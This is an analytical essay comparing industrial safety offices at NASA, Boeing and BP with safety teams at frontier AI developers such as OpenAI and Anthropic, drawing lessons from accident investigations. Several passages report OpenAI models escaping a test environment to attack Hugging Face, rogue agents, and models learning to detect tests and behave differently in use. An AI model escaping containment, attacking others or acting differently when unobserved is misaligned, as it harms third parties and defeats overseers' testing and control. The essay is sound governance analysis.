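# Applying aviation, spaceflight and energy safety-office precedents to AI developers, and where they fail to fit

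## Safety offices in industry and safety teams at AI developers

Organizations that build aircraft, launch rockets, refine oil or run reactors usually have a safety office, which checks work against safety requirements and reports whether it meets them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, have AI safety teams, which study, test or limit the dangers of those models. The two look alike from outside, so when a developer reorganizes its safety staff or loses their leader, somebody usually compares it to NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, or BP before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. The comparison implies that a weakened safety unit preceded those disasters and that the developer should expect a disaster too.

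Board members, regulators, journalists and employees who hear an AI developer's safety team compared to an industrial safety office have to decide whether the comparison is sound. A typical case arose in the summer of 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relied on the Financial Times, reported the end of OpenAI's preparedness team, whose job was to assess whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways of containing them. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff inside existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects. Whether OpenAI lost a safety office or only reorganized its staff depends on what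 a safety office does and how much of that work the preparedness team was doing.

### One hazard, from discovery to review

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an engineer designing a rocket stage notices that a fuel valve could stick open after the engine shuts down and feed a fire. The steps that follow are roughly those of MIL-STD-882, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard. Civilian industries have their own versions.

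The safety office logs the hazard with its cause and effect, then grades how severe the event would be and how often it is likely to happen. Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, and any death counts as catastrophic. The two grades together give a level of risk, which is high for this valve.

The office and the designers then set a requirement. Designers should remove the hazard if they can and otherwise add hardware that controls it. They use warning lights, and then training, only when hardware will not work, because people forget their training. Here the requirement is two valves in series, each able to close within half a second at the coldest temperature the stage will meet, so that a single stuck valve does not feed a fire.

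Verification means showing that the hardware meets the requirement, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. The design team runs the test and the safety office examines the evidence. Suppose the second valve takes seven tenths of a second in the cold. A redesign would add three months to the schedule, so the project manager asks for a waiver, which is written permission to depart from a requirement. A waiver gives reasons and usually has limits, such as covering only this valve on this flight. The safety office gives its opinion on the added risk, but a manager decides whether to accept it, and greater risks require a more senior manager. Under the US military rules, a project manager may accept a medium risk, while a high one goes to the service's top acquisition official.

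Before launch, a review board goes through the hazard log. Every hazard needs either proof that the design controls it or the signature of someone authorized to accept the remaining risk. A safety office holds a gate when work, such as a launch, cannot proceed past a decision point without the office's consent. Many safety offices take part in the review without holding a gate, and the two arrangements can look much the same on paper.

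After the stage flies, inspectors find scorching beside the slow valve. The office reopens the entry, looks for similar marks on earlier flights, and asks whether the reasons for the waiver still hold. A manager who wants to fly the same valve again has to make a new case for it. If people had died, someone outside the project would probably have led the main inquiry, as the National Transportation Safety Board does in American civil aviation.

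### One model, from training to monitoring

Research staff plan and operate the training run that produces a new AI model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI began such a run on August 28, 2026, for a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public release at the time. Risk starts well before release, because staff run the model inside the company to test it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-source models. According to The Next Web, months passed before anyone detected this. The first safeguards therefore belong around the computers used for training and testing, which are run mostly by research and security engineers.

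Testers then check the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computers, or doing AI research with little human help. They compare the results with thresholds in the developer's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needs them during development as well. The preparedness team used to be the natural owner of these tests, and the subject leads under Jain are now. Outside testers also do some of the work.

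The results determine the safeguards: training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who has access, and protecting the model against theft. Safety staff design many of these safeguards, and product and security engineers build them. Some safety staff then test the finished safeguards by trying to break them.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release a model, the company's leaders decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻 goes further in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, reporting that the committee has final approval over safety decisions. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that its cyber capabilities had reached the critical threshold, but the company did not say who had made the decision.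 Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that around the start of October the company shelved a launch of Astra because the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests. These cases show that someone at OpenAI sometimes says no, but not that a safety team holds a gate in the sense above, because an executive who follows the team's advice once may decline it later.

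At launch, the developer publishes a safety report, also called a system card, on what the tests found and which safeguards are in place. It then monitors the system, partly with automated tools, and investigates itself when something goes wrong, which can be a large job. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions OpenAI's search through 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

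### Five jobs

A valve and an AI model go through similar stages, but safety offices in industry and safety teams at AI developers usually do different work. A safety unit can have five jobs: setting requirements, checking whether work meets them, deciding whether it can proceed, doing research, and investigating incidents.

| Job | Industrial safety office | AI safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | In part; applies rules from regulators and standards bodies to a given design | Largely; drafts the developer's own safety framework |
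| Checking them | Yes, its main work | Yes, through tests of capabilities and safeguards |
| Holding a gate | Often | Seldom; advises the executives who decide |
| Research | Little | Often a large share of its work |
| Investigating incidents | Smaller ones; outside bodies usually lead on major accidents | Yes, together with other company staff |

A single developer may divide safety research and checking among several teams. OpenAI's superalignment team researched how to control systems smarter than people, while its preparedness team mostly tested models and planned safeguards. OpenAI lost research when it dissolved the superalignment team in 2024. If the Financial Times is right, it has since closed the preparedness team too, which left the checking without a single owner. An industrial precedent about a safety office that stopped checking hardware is therefore much more relevant to the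 preparedness team than to the superalignment team.

How well a unit does any of these jobs depends partly on its independence from the managers responsible for schedule, cost and sales. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company merged safety and research under a new vice president in July 2026, when its head of safety left. One executive is now responsible both for making models more capable and for saying when they are too dangerous. This seems to reduce the safety team's independence, but The Next Web also gives the argument for merging, which is that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, and that its members may know the models less well than the engineers who build them. Moving the cyber specialist in with the engineers may therefore improve the specialist's information but reduce their independence. Which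 matters more depends on the job. A researcher probably benefits from working close to the model, while someone who has to refuse a launch needs a manager with no stake in the launch date.

Erosion is the gradual loss of a safety unit's staff, money, independence, information or authority. A unit seldom loses all five at once. A team can keep its researchers and its budget while executives stop waiting for its test results, and a headcount would not reveal this loss of authority.

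### The case for learning from reactors and airports

People in AI safety have been drawing lessons from industrial accidents for years. *Organizational Risks*, a chapter of the AI Safety Book textbook, uses the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters to show that catastrophe does not require competition or malice. It recommends that AI developers adopt the habits of "high reliability organizations", such as preparing for surprises. The most forceful recent version of the argument is David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, after he resigned. Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches.

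Robinson starts from OpenAI's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards, which the company calls iterative deployment. In the passages that Bot Mutiny reproduces from TechCrunch, he writes that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing in scale as the systems grow more capable. He cites as evidence the attack on Hugging Face and the further cases of rogue agents that OpenAI kept finding afterwards. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he calls such mistakes typical, given how quickly and flexibly people at the company work. He does not blame careless individuals for them. He concludes that the "time for trial and error is over" (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026).

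The argument depends more on the size of the failures than on their number. Trial and error works well when each error does little harm. If a chatbot gives a foolish answer, the company corrects it in the next version. Each correction makes the same failure less likely but doesn't limit the harm from the next new one, so total harm can rise even as failures become rarer. Someone who thinks the worst plausible AI failure is still recoverable can accept Robinson's premise about periodic failures and go on deploying iteratively. Nobody can do both if they think, as Robinson clearly does, that a single failure could be irreversible.

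He instead wants AI companies to run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's slip does not end in disaster. Two barriers that each fail once in a hundred times, for unrelated reasons, fail together once in ten thousand. If the same hurried team configured both on the same afternoon, their failures are no longer unrelated and much of the benefit is lost. In one incident from the essay, the missing layer was one that would act on an alarm. According to 华尔街见闻's rather excited retelling, a monitoring system at OpenAI raised an alarm about a model in training but did not stop the run, and staff stopped it by hand two and a half hours later.

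Slow planning would hurt an AI developer more than a nuclear developer. Twelve model launches in three and a half years is an average of at least one every three and a half months. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute about reactors to power data centers, say a nuclear plant usually takes ten to twenty years to develop. Even a small move toward that timeline would mean fewer and later models, while rivals might not wait. Robinson seems to recognize this, since he holds that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the company.

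He also says that AI companies lack the knowledge, that "other people do" have it, and that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. He can speak only for the colleagues he met, who may not represent the whole staff. It also follows that he didn't learn how reactors and airports work from colleagues who had run them. His account of how OpenAI prepares a launch is as good as the public is likely to get.

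OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He listed changes under way: tighter security in research and testing environments, training models to do tasks responsibly as well as completely, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring that catches worrying behavior earlier in training. The shelved Astra launch supports his claim that OpenAI holds back models, and some of the changes are layers of the kind Robinson asks for. But in his statement Pusateri did not address the claim that trial and error guarantees failures, and improvements listed after a run of incidents are hard to distinguish from trial and error. He also did not mention hiring anyone from aviation or nuclear power.

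Robinson does not think borrowed practice would be enough. According to 华尔街见闻, he also recommends that companies develop new science to make models choose safely when nobody is watching, and that they do so before building much stronger systems. He considers current measures of how well models match human values coarse, and he warns that models are getting better at noticing tests and may behave differently once in use. This problem did not arise with the rocket's slow valve, which could not detect that it was being tested.

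Three differences between these industries and AI developers could make the comparison fail. AI safety teams do open-ended research and have few settled standards to enforce. No regulator licenses their work. When an AI system fails, there may be no single physical failure to investigate.

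## What investigators found before Columbia, the 737 MAX crashes and Texas City

The investigators' findings on the three disasters differ more than the usual comparison with AI developers suggests. NASA had never made the space shuttle's safety staff independent, and it also cut their numbers. Boeing had more than a thousand employees checking its aircraft for the government, and many reported pressure from inside the company. BP's Texas City refinery had its best record ever on everyday injuries in the year before it exploded. A board member told that an AI developer is "like NASA" needs to ask which of these failures the speaker means.

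### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and struck its left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered through the damage, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) identified the foam as the physical cause but held that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". The report explained that culture through events going back more than a decade.

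Over the ten years before the Columbia accident, the shuttle program lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power, while NASA as a whole lost 13 percent. NASA made most of the savings by shrinking the shuttle workforce, which fell from 30,091 people in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, including contractors. The number of civil servants fell faster, from 3,781 to 1,718, and the headquarters staff assigned to the shuttle fell from 120 to 12.

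In 1995, a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and advised NASA to shrink its safety, reliability and quality assurance work "without reducing safety". The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after the Apollo 1 fire, replied that this view "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton because he was worried about a specific cut. Kennedy had always had government and contractor engineering teams check each other's work, and NASA was about to drop the duplication to save money.

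NASA took Kraft's advice. In 1996 it handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance, and moved from what it called "oversight" to "insight." Government inspectors, who had looked at the hardware under oversight, now mostly reviewed the contractor's figures and audited its work. The program cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half.

The Columbia board considered whether tight budgets had threatened safe operation and concluded that "there is no straightforward answer". It did not say that the cuts caused the accident. An outside analysis in 1994 had judged the early reductions "a healthy tightening up", and the board found no evidence that consolidating the contracts had by itself added technical risk. By 2000, NASA had also recognized that it had cut too far and had begun hiring again. Still, the board found that by 2003 the program was "operating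 too close to too many margins". A falling headcount is a reason to look at what the remaining staff can no longer do, but it doesn't show which hazard they will miss.

The remaining safety staff was also funded largely by the program it was checking. The shuttle program bought services from the safety organization at each NASA space center, so the program's budget determined how much checking it received. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had objected to this arrangement in 1990, but NASA had never changed it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that one division chief at Johnson Space Center simultaneously represented the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters on safety matters. Before each launch, he was supposed to give headquarters an independent assessment of activities that were partly his own. The shuttle program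 manager, who was formally responsible for the shuttle's safety, had a safety staff of one.

After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, the Rogers Commission described NASA's safety system as "silent" and called for a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and left the centers' safety staff dependent on other programs for funds.

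The shuttle's safety office had never been independent, so the usual account, in which its independence eroded, needs correcting. In the 1990s NASA did lose staff, money, inspection points and a second layer of review at Kennedy. Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, quotes the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, on "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", which is a fair description of those changes. But the board also wrote that a sound process would need more independence than NASA had "ever been willing to give its safety organizations".

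Bryan O'Connor's career shows how little one determined person could do about this. O'Connor ran the shuttle program from headquarters until 1996, when NASA decided to move its management back to Johnson Space Center, where it had been before Challenger. He told his superiors "It is a safety issue", lost the argument and resigned. In 2002 he returned as head of the headquarters safety office. During Columbia's last flight, a colleague asked him about getting pictures of the damaged wing, and he deferred to the program's managers.

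#### How foam became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger and described what she called "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a known departure from requirements because nothing bad has yet followed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same pattern in how NASA had handled earlier foam loss.

The shuttle's specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the vehicle. The tank shed such debris on the first flight, in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 of the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. Shuttles returned from later flights with an average of 143 gouges. Engineers tried several fixes, such as drilling holes to let trapped gas escape from the foam, but the shedding continued. In 1983 a large piece broke off the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where the shuttle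 joins the tank, in the first known loss of this kind. Managers closed the matter once technicians had repaired the tiles, and the paperwork did not mention any correction to the foam. In 1988 debris knocked a tile off Atlantis, and the shuttle may have escaped a burn-through only because there happened to be a thick aluminum plate underneath.

Managers became less alarmed by the foam with each safe landing. They began to call strikes "in-family", meaning within the range of past experience, and to treat them as damage to repair between flights. Some documents described the foam as an "accepted risk" and others as "not a safety-of-flight issue". People used the two labels almost interchangeably, although only the first meant admitting that the foam could destroy the shuttle. Unlike the manager with the scorched rocket valve, NASA's managers no longer made a new case for flying again and only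 restated the old one.

In October 2002, a piece of the bipod ramp came off during another launch of Atlantis and hit one of the booster rockets. NASA had previously recorded each such loss it noticed as an in-flight anomaly, which meant someone had to resolve the problem before the next launch or show that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. This time managers ordered a study instead, and let its deadline slip until after the next two scheduled flights, the second of which was Columbia's. The board thought the space station's timetable had influenced the decision. NASA had promised to launch a connecting module by February 19, 2004, which meant ten flights in under sixteen months, and headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that anyone was under undue pressure, but the workforce said otherwise, and the board believed the workforce.

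NASA's headquarters safety office contributed to the mistake. At the readiness review for the flight after Atlantis, it presented an estimate that the foam had a 99 percent chance of staying on. Its analysts had counted only the 61 flights since the last foam loss they knew of, which excluded three earlier losses. They had also combined the left ramp with the right one, which had no observed losses, and assumed the foam stayed on whenever no camera had a view of it. The board recounted and found seven losses, including Columbia's, on the 72 flights with usable pictures of the left ramp, or about one in ten. Over ten flights, a 1 percent risk per flight gives roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one loss, while a 10 percent risk gives about two chances in three. More authority for the safety office would not have helped here, because its figure was wrong.

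#### Sixteen days in orbit

The day after Columbia's launch, analysts reviewing film of it saw the foam strike. Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a team to assess the damage, but the film did not show what had happened to the wing, and their computer model, Crater, was meant for far smaller impacts. They wanted the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

Staff made three separate requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. A Defense Department official had already begun looking for suitable equipment when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the search called off. Managers asked who had a "mandatory requirement" for the images, but the engineers could not show that they needed pictures without evidence of serious damage, which they needed the pictures to get. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that people who want to go ahead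 with a dangerous undertaking should have to show that it is safe, and that "NASA inverted this burden of proof" by requiring the engineers to show that it was unsafe. Some managers said afterwards that nothing could have saved the crew. The board disagreed, and worked out a rescue and a repair that might have brought them home.

When investigators asked the engineers why they had not pushed harder, members of the team said that anyone who raised contrary views about mission safety risked ridicule from peers and managers. A landing-gear specialist at NASA's Langley Research Center simulated a landing on two flat tires, which the foam strike could have caused. He planned to do the work after hours because nobody in charge had asked for it. He sent the reassuring results to a wide list of colleagues, but the worst ones only to his managers and a few engineers. Safety representatives attended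 meetings at every level and said very little. This may be the most useful detail for anyone judging an organization from outside, because an attendance list would have shown that the safety staff were where they ought to be, but not that they rarely spoke.

#### An independent technical authority

The board's main organizational remedy was to give the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct authority over all of the shuttle's safety staff, and to create an independent technical authority. The engineers in this new authority would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only they could grant waivers. They would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for themselves that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

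The board emphasized waivers because it had found in NASA's files that the program had granted 3,233 of them for components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and had left more than a third of them unreviewed for ten years. The board took its model from the US Navy's reactor and submarine safety programs, where the people responsible for technical requirements are separate from the people who run the project. In the reactor program, those engineers share responsibility for safety with the safety office that oversees them. A company would therefore be following the board's advice badly if it gave its safety office a grander title and a seat at more meetings but still let project managers decide which requirements to waive.

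### The 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software acting on a false reading from one sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing employees had certified much of the aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

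Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's own employees determine whether its product meets the rules. Boeing begins by applying to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves a design, or for an amendment to an existing one. It chose an amendment for the MAX, the twelfth derivative of an airliner certified in 1967. Boeing and the FAA then settle which rules apply. Boeing writes certification plans, each explaining how it will show that some part of the aircraft complies, and the FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate.

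Boeing's engineers run the tests and write up the analysis. For a delegated item, a different Boeing employee, known as an authorized representative, examines the evidence and finds on the FAA's behalf that the design complies. FAA staff supervise the representatives, review the items the agency did not delegate, and issue the certificate.

A little over forty FAA staff oversaw the approximately 1,500 Boeing employees who worked in this system. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans at the outset and 79 by November 2016. The head of the Boeing employees' unit, Beth Pasztor, was also the company's vice president for safety, security and compliance in commercial airplanes, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing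 737 MAX* (2020).

Such a system has advantages, since Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any official could, and a regulator that did all the work itself would need a far larger staff. But it puts a person who may have to reject a design on the payroll of the company that wants it approved.

#### How Boeing assessed MCAS

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

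Boeing's analysts considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer when it should not. For normal flight, they rated the effect "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". FAA guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion, and it does not allow any single fault to cause a catastrophe. The "major" rating allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two vanes measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

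The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognize the fault and correct it within about four seconds. When the National Transportation Safety Board reviewed Boeing's assessment in 2019, it found that the company had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer. Boeing had not simulated a failed sensor, which would also have set off several other cockpit alarms. The House committee's investigators found that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

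In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it, and the inspector general found that key FAA engineers were unfamiliar with it. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It had a commercial reason to keep the software inconspicuous, because it had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without simulator training and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the training turned out to be necessary.

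All of this could happen without anyone ignoring a requirement. Boeing and the FAA both said afterwards that the certification had followed the regulations, which did not reassure the committee. An authorized representative who accepted the "major" rating could have checked all the later work, found it in order and signed. Independence would have helped only if it had led someone to question the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

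#### The survey and the later findings

In November 2016, as the MAX neared approval, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about undue pressure, meaning interference with the judgments they made for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39 percent said they had perceived it, and 29 percent were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. The House committee obtained the survey and published its results. The figures reflect the perceptions of those who chose to answer and do not show how often pressure changed a finding. But the FAA relied on these representatives to resist pressure, and Boeing had their answers two years before the first crash.

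The committee also described a representative who worried that same year that MCAS might activate repeatedly and that pilots would struggle to keep control, as happened in both accidents. He raised the concern inside Boeing, where nobody dealt with it properly, and did not tell the FAA. AirInsight (2020), a trade publication, describes a wider pattern in which Boeing either addressed internal concerns about MCAS inadequately or dismissed them.

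The House committee's investigation took 18 months and drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, and a "culture of concealment" among the five main factors the committee found. The committee also blamed the FAA for what it called grossly insufficient oversight. Democratic staff wrote the report, and its language is sometimes prosecutorial, but its account of the technical assumptions agrees with that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which had no partisan interest.

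Congress then ordered an outside review of how manufacturers use their delegated powers. The FAA's 24-member expert panel published its findings on Boeing in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. It found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture, and confusion among employees about how to report concerns. By then, Boeing had reorganized the unit so that representatives no longer reported to the managers whose work they judged. The panel considered this an improvement but thought retaliation remained possible, because managers could still affect a representative's salary and furlough ranking.

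### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes components for gasoline. They overfilled a tall distillation tower. A gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack, formed a cloud of vapor and caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people, who were in or near work trailers parked close by, and injured 180.

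The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, published its report on Texas City in 2007. It found that BP had sought a 25 percent cut in the refinery's fixed costs in 1999, soon after acquiring the plant in its merger with Amoco, and another 25 percent cut for 2005. Much of the equipment was already in disrepair. The outdated vent stack released vapor straight into the air, and the owners had passed up several chances to replace it with a flare, which burns vapor off safely. BP had also reduced operator training and staffing.

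James Baker, the former secretary of state, led a separate panel that BP set up on the Chemical Safety Board's recommendation. The panel examined all five of BP's US refineries and was more cautious about the role of money. It did not find enough evidence to conclude that BP had deliberately withheld funds from safety projects. The two findings are compatible because an executive who asks for a 25 percent cut in fixed costs has not decided to leave any particular stack in place, and the local manager who leaves it there may never record that money was the reason. For this reason, there is usually no memo, at BP or elsewhere, that shows a decision to sacrifice safety to the budget.

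Both inquiries found that BP's managers had been watching the rate of everyday injuries to workers, such as falls, cuts and strained backs. BP had worked hard to reduce these injuries, and in 2004 Texas City recorded the lowest injury rate in its history, about a third of the refining industry average. The Baker panel concluded that BP had mistaken the improving rates for a sign that process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and releases in industrial plants, was acceptable too.

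Managers can easily mistake a low injury rate for evidence that a refinery is safe from major explosions. Everyday injuries are frequent enough that a manager can see the rate change from year to year and reward people for lowering it. Major explosions are so rare that a refinery may go decades without one, whether or not its alarms work. The two kinds of accident also have different causes. Gloves and handrails prevent many injuries but do nothing about a faulty gauge on a distillation tower. Managers at Texas City kept relying on the injury rate even after three workers died there in 2004, the year the rate reached a record low.

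Texas City had better evidence of danger than its injury statistics. The Chemical Safety Board found that most start-ups of the tower in the previous five years had involved abnormally high liquid levels. Operators had learned to run it above the level in the written procedure because too little liquid could damage other equipment. Managers neither investigated these deviations nor corrected the procedure. The vent stack had also released flammable vapor several times before. Shortly before the explosion, consultants hired by the plant's manager reported that they had never seen a site where the thought "I could die today" was so real to so many hourly workers.

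### Seven candidate lessons

The findings suggest seven lessons about how safety units fail. These lessons are tentative because the investigators wrote about organizations that had disasters, not about those that had the same faults but no disaster.

1. Reporting line. A safety unit should answer to someone who is not responsible for schedule, cost or sales. At Johnson Space Center one official spoke for the shuttle program and for those who were supposed to check it.

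2. Authority to stop work. A safety unit needs a gate, and advice is not a substitute for one. A NASA task force warned in 2002 that the agency had no truly independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission, and proposed giving one a "key" without which no shuttle could launch.

3. Control of resources. A unit that draws its money from the project it checks is weaker for it, whatever the organization chart shows. The Columbia board found that this dependence hampered the shuttle's safety staff as independent advisers.

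4. Burden of proof. Those who want to proceed should have to show that it is safe. Columbia's managers made engineers show that the foam strike was dangerous, and denied them the pictures that might have done so.

5. Normalization of deviance. Each departure from a requirement needs a fresh justification, and "it was fine last time" is not one. NASA flew for 22 years with foam loss that its specifications prohibited, and Texas City's operators routinely overfilled the tower.

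6. Misleading measures. A good number can describe the wrong hazard or rest on a bad count. BP read low injury rates as evidence of process safety, and NASA's safety office put the chance of the foam staying on at 99 percent.

7. Pressure on dissenters. People who know of a problem keep quiet if speaking up could cost them their standing or their pay. In Boeing's survey, 29 percent of the responding representatives worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure, and Columbia's engineers feared ridicule.

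## Does the team enforce a standard or do research?

Investigators of all three disasters could compare what people had done with an existing requirement, such as NASA's rule against shedding dangerous debris or BP's written procedure for the tower. An AI safety team has few such requirements, and its own company wrote most of them. Much of the team's work is finding out what the requirements should be. When the team shrinks, some of those questions may go unanswered, which is harder to notice than a missed check.

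### The one-in-a-billion rule

American regulators require any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which in FAA guidance means about one in a billion flight hours. The figure has a simple derivation. When regulators worked it out, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. New designs were to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily as the FAA itself put it, that an airliner's systems can fail catastrophically in about a hundred ways, and they divided the allowance equally:

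1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

Nobody checks by flying whether a design meets the target of at most one in a billion per flight hour for each type of catastrophic failure, because a thousand airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would need more than three centuries to log a billion hours. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often enough of them would fail together to cause a catastrophe. The calculation can be wrong, and the target rests on a guess that an airliner has about a hundred such types of failure. Still, an engineer who calculates one in ten million can tell the project manager that the design misses the target by a factor of a hundred. The manager can dispute the arithmetic but can't reply that the design feels safe enough, and nobody on the project can relax the target to suit the schedule.

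Software does not wear out, so engineers have no failure rate to put into this calculation. Aviation regulators instead govern how carefully companies write and check it. Under DO-178C, a standard from the industry body RTCA that the FAA accepts, software receives a design assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have, from A (catastrophe) to E (no effect on safety). A company must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. At level A, testers must show that every condition in a program's decisions can change the decision's outcome by itself, and someone other than the author must do the verification for 30 of the objectives.

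None of this proves that the software is free of errors. The level depends on an earlier judgment about what a failure would do, so a company that underrates a failure also checks the code less strictly. Boeing gave MCAS a "major" rating, which corresponds to level C.

Type certification also gives inspectors a fixed design to check. The manufacturer defines the aircraft in drawings, specifications and software versions, and inspectors confirm that a test aircraft matches them before an official test counts. The applicable rules normally stay the same for five years from the application. After approval, a major design change needs its own approval. Boeing applied for the MAX's amended certificate in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. During those five years, Boeing did make one important change to the design when it extended MCAS.

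### Thresholds that developers write and amend

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job without people. In cybersecurity, "Critical" means finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human help. The self-improvement threshold is the most numerical. A model can reach "Critical" there by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

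Two honest testers could disagree about whether a novice received "meaningful" help, and no outside body has set a test to settle it. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, and in 2025 it removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, on conditions that include publicly acknowledging the change. An aircraft manufacturer must meet the one-in-a-billion target even if a competitor has missed it.

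Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes the company's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level of capability. The early policy also had some fixed testing rules, such as a sixfold buffer between the models tested and the level of concern. Anthropic replaced those with more general rules in October 2024, arguing that specific methods go out of date. It kept the central rule that, under the earlier text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after implementing the matching safeguards.

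#### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended that arrangement. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as dropping the pledge to pause. Anthropic now publishes one list of safeguards it plans to put in place whatever its competitors do, and another of more demanding safeguards it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to following alone. It also sets public, nonbinding goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and openly grades its progress toward them.

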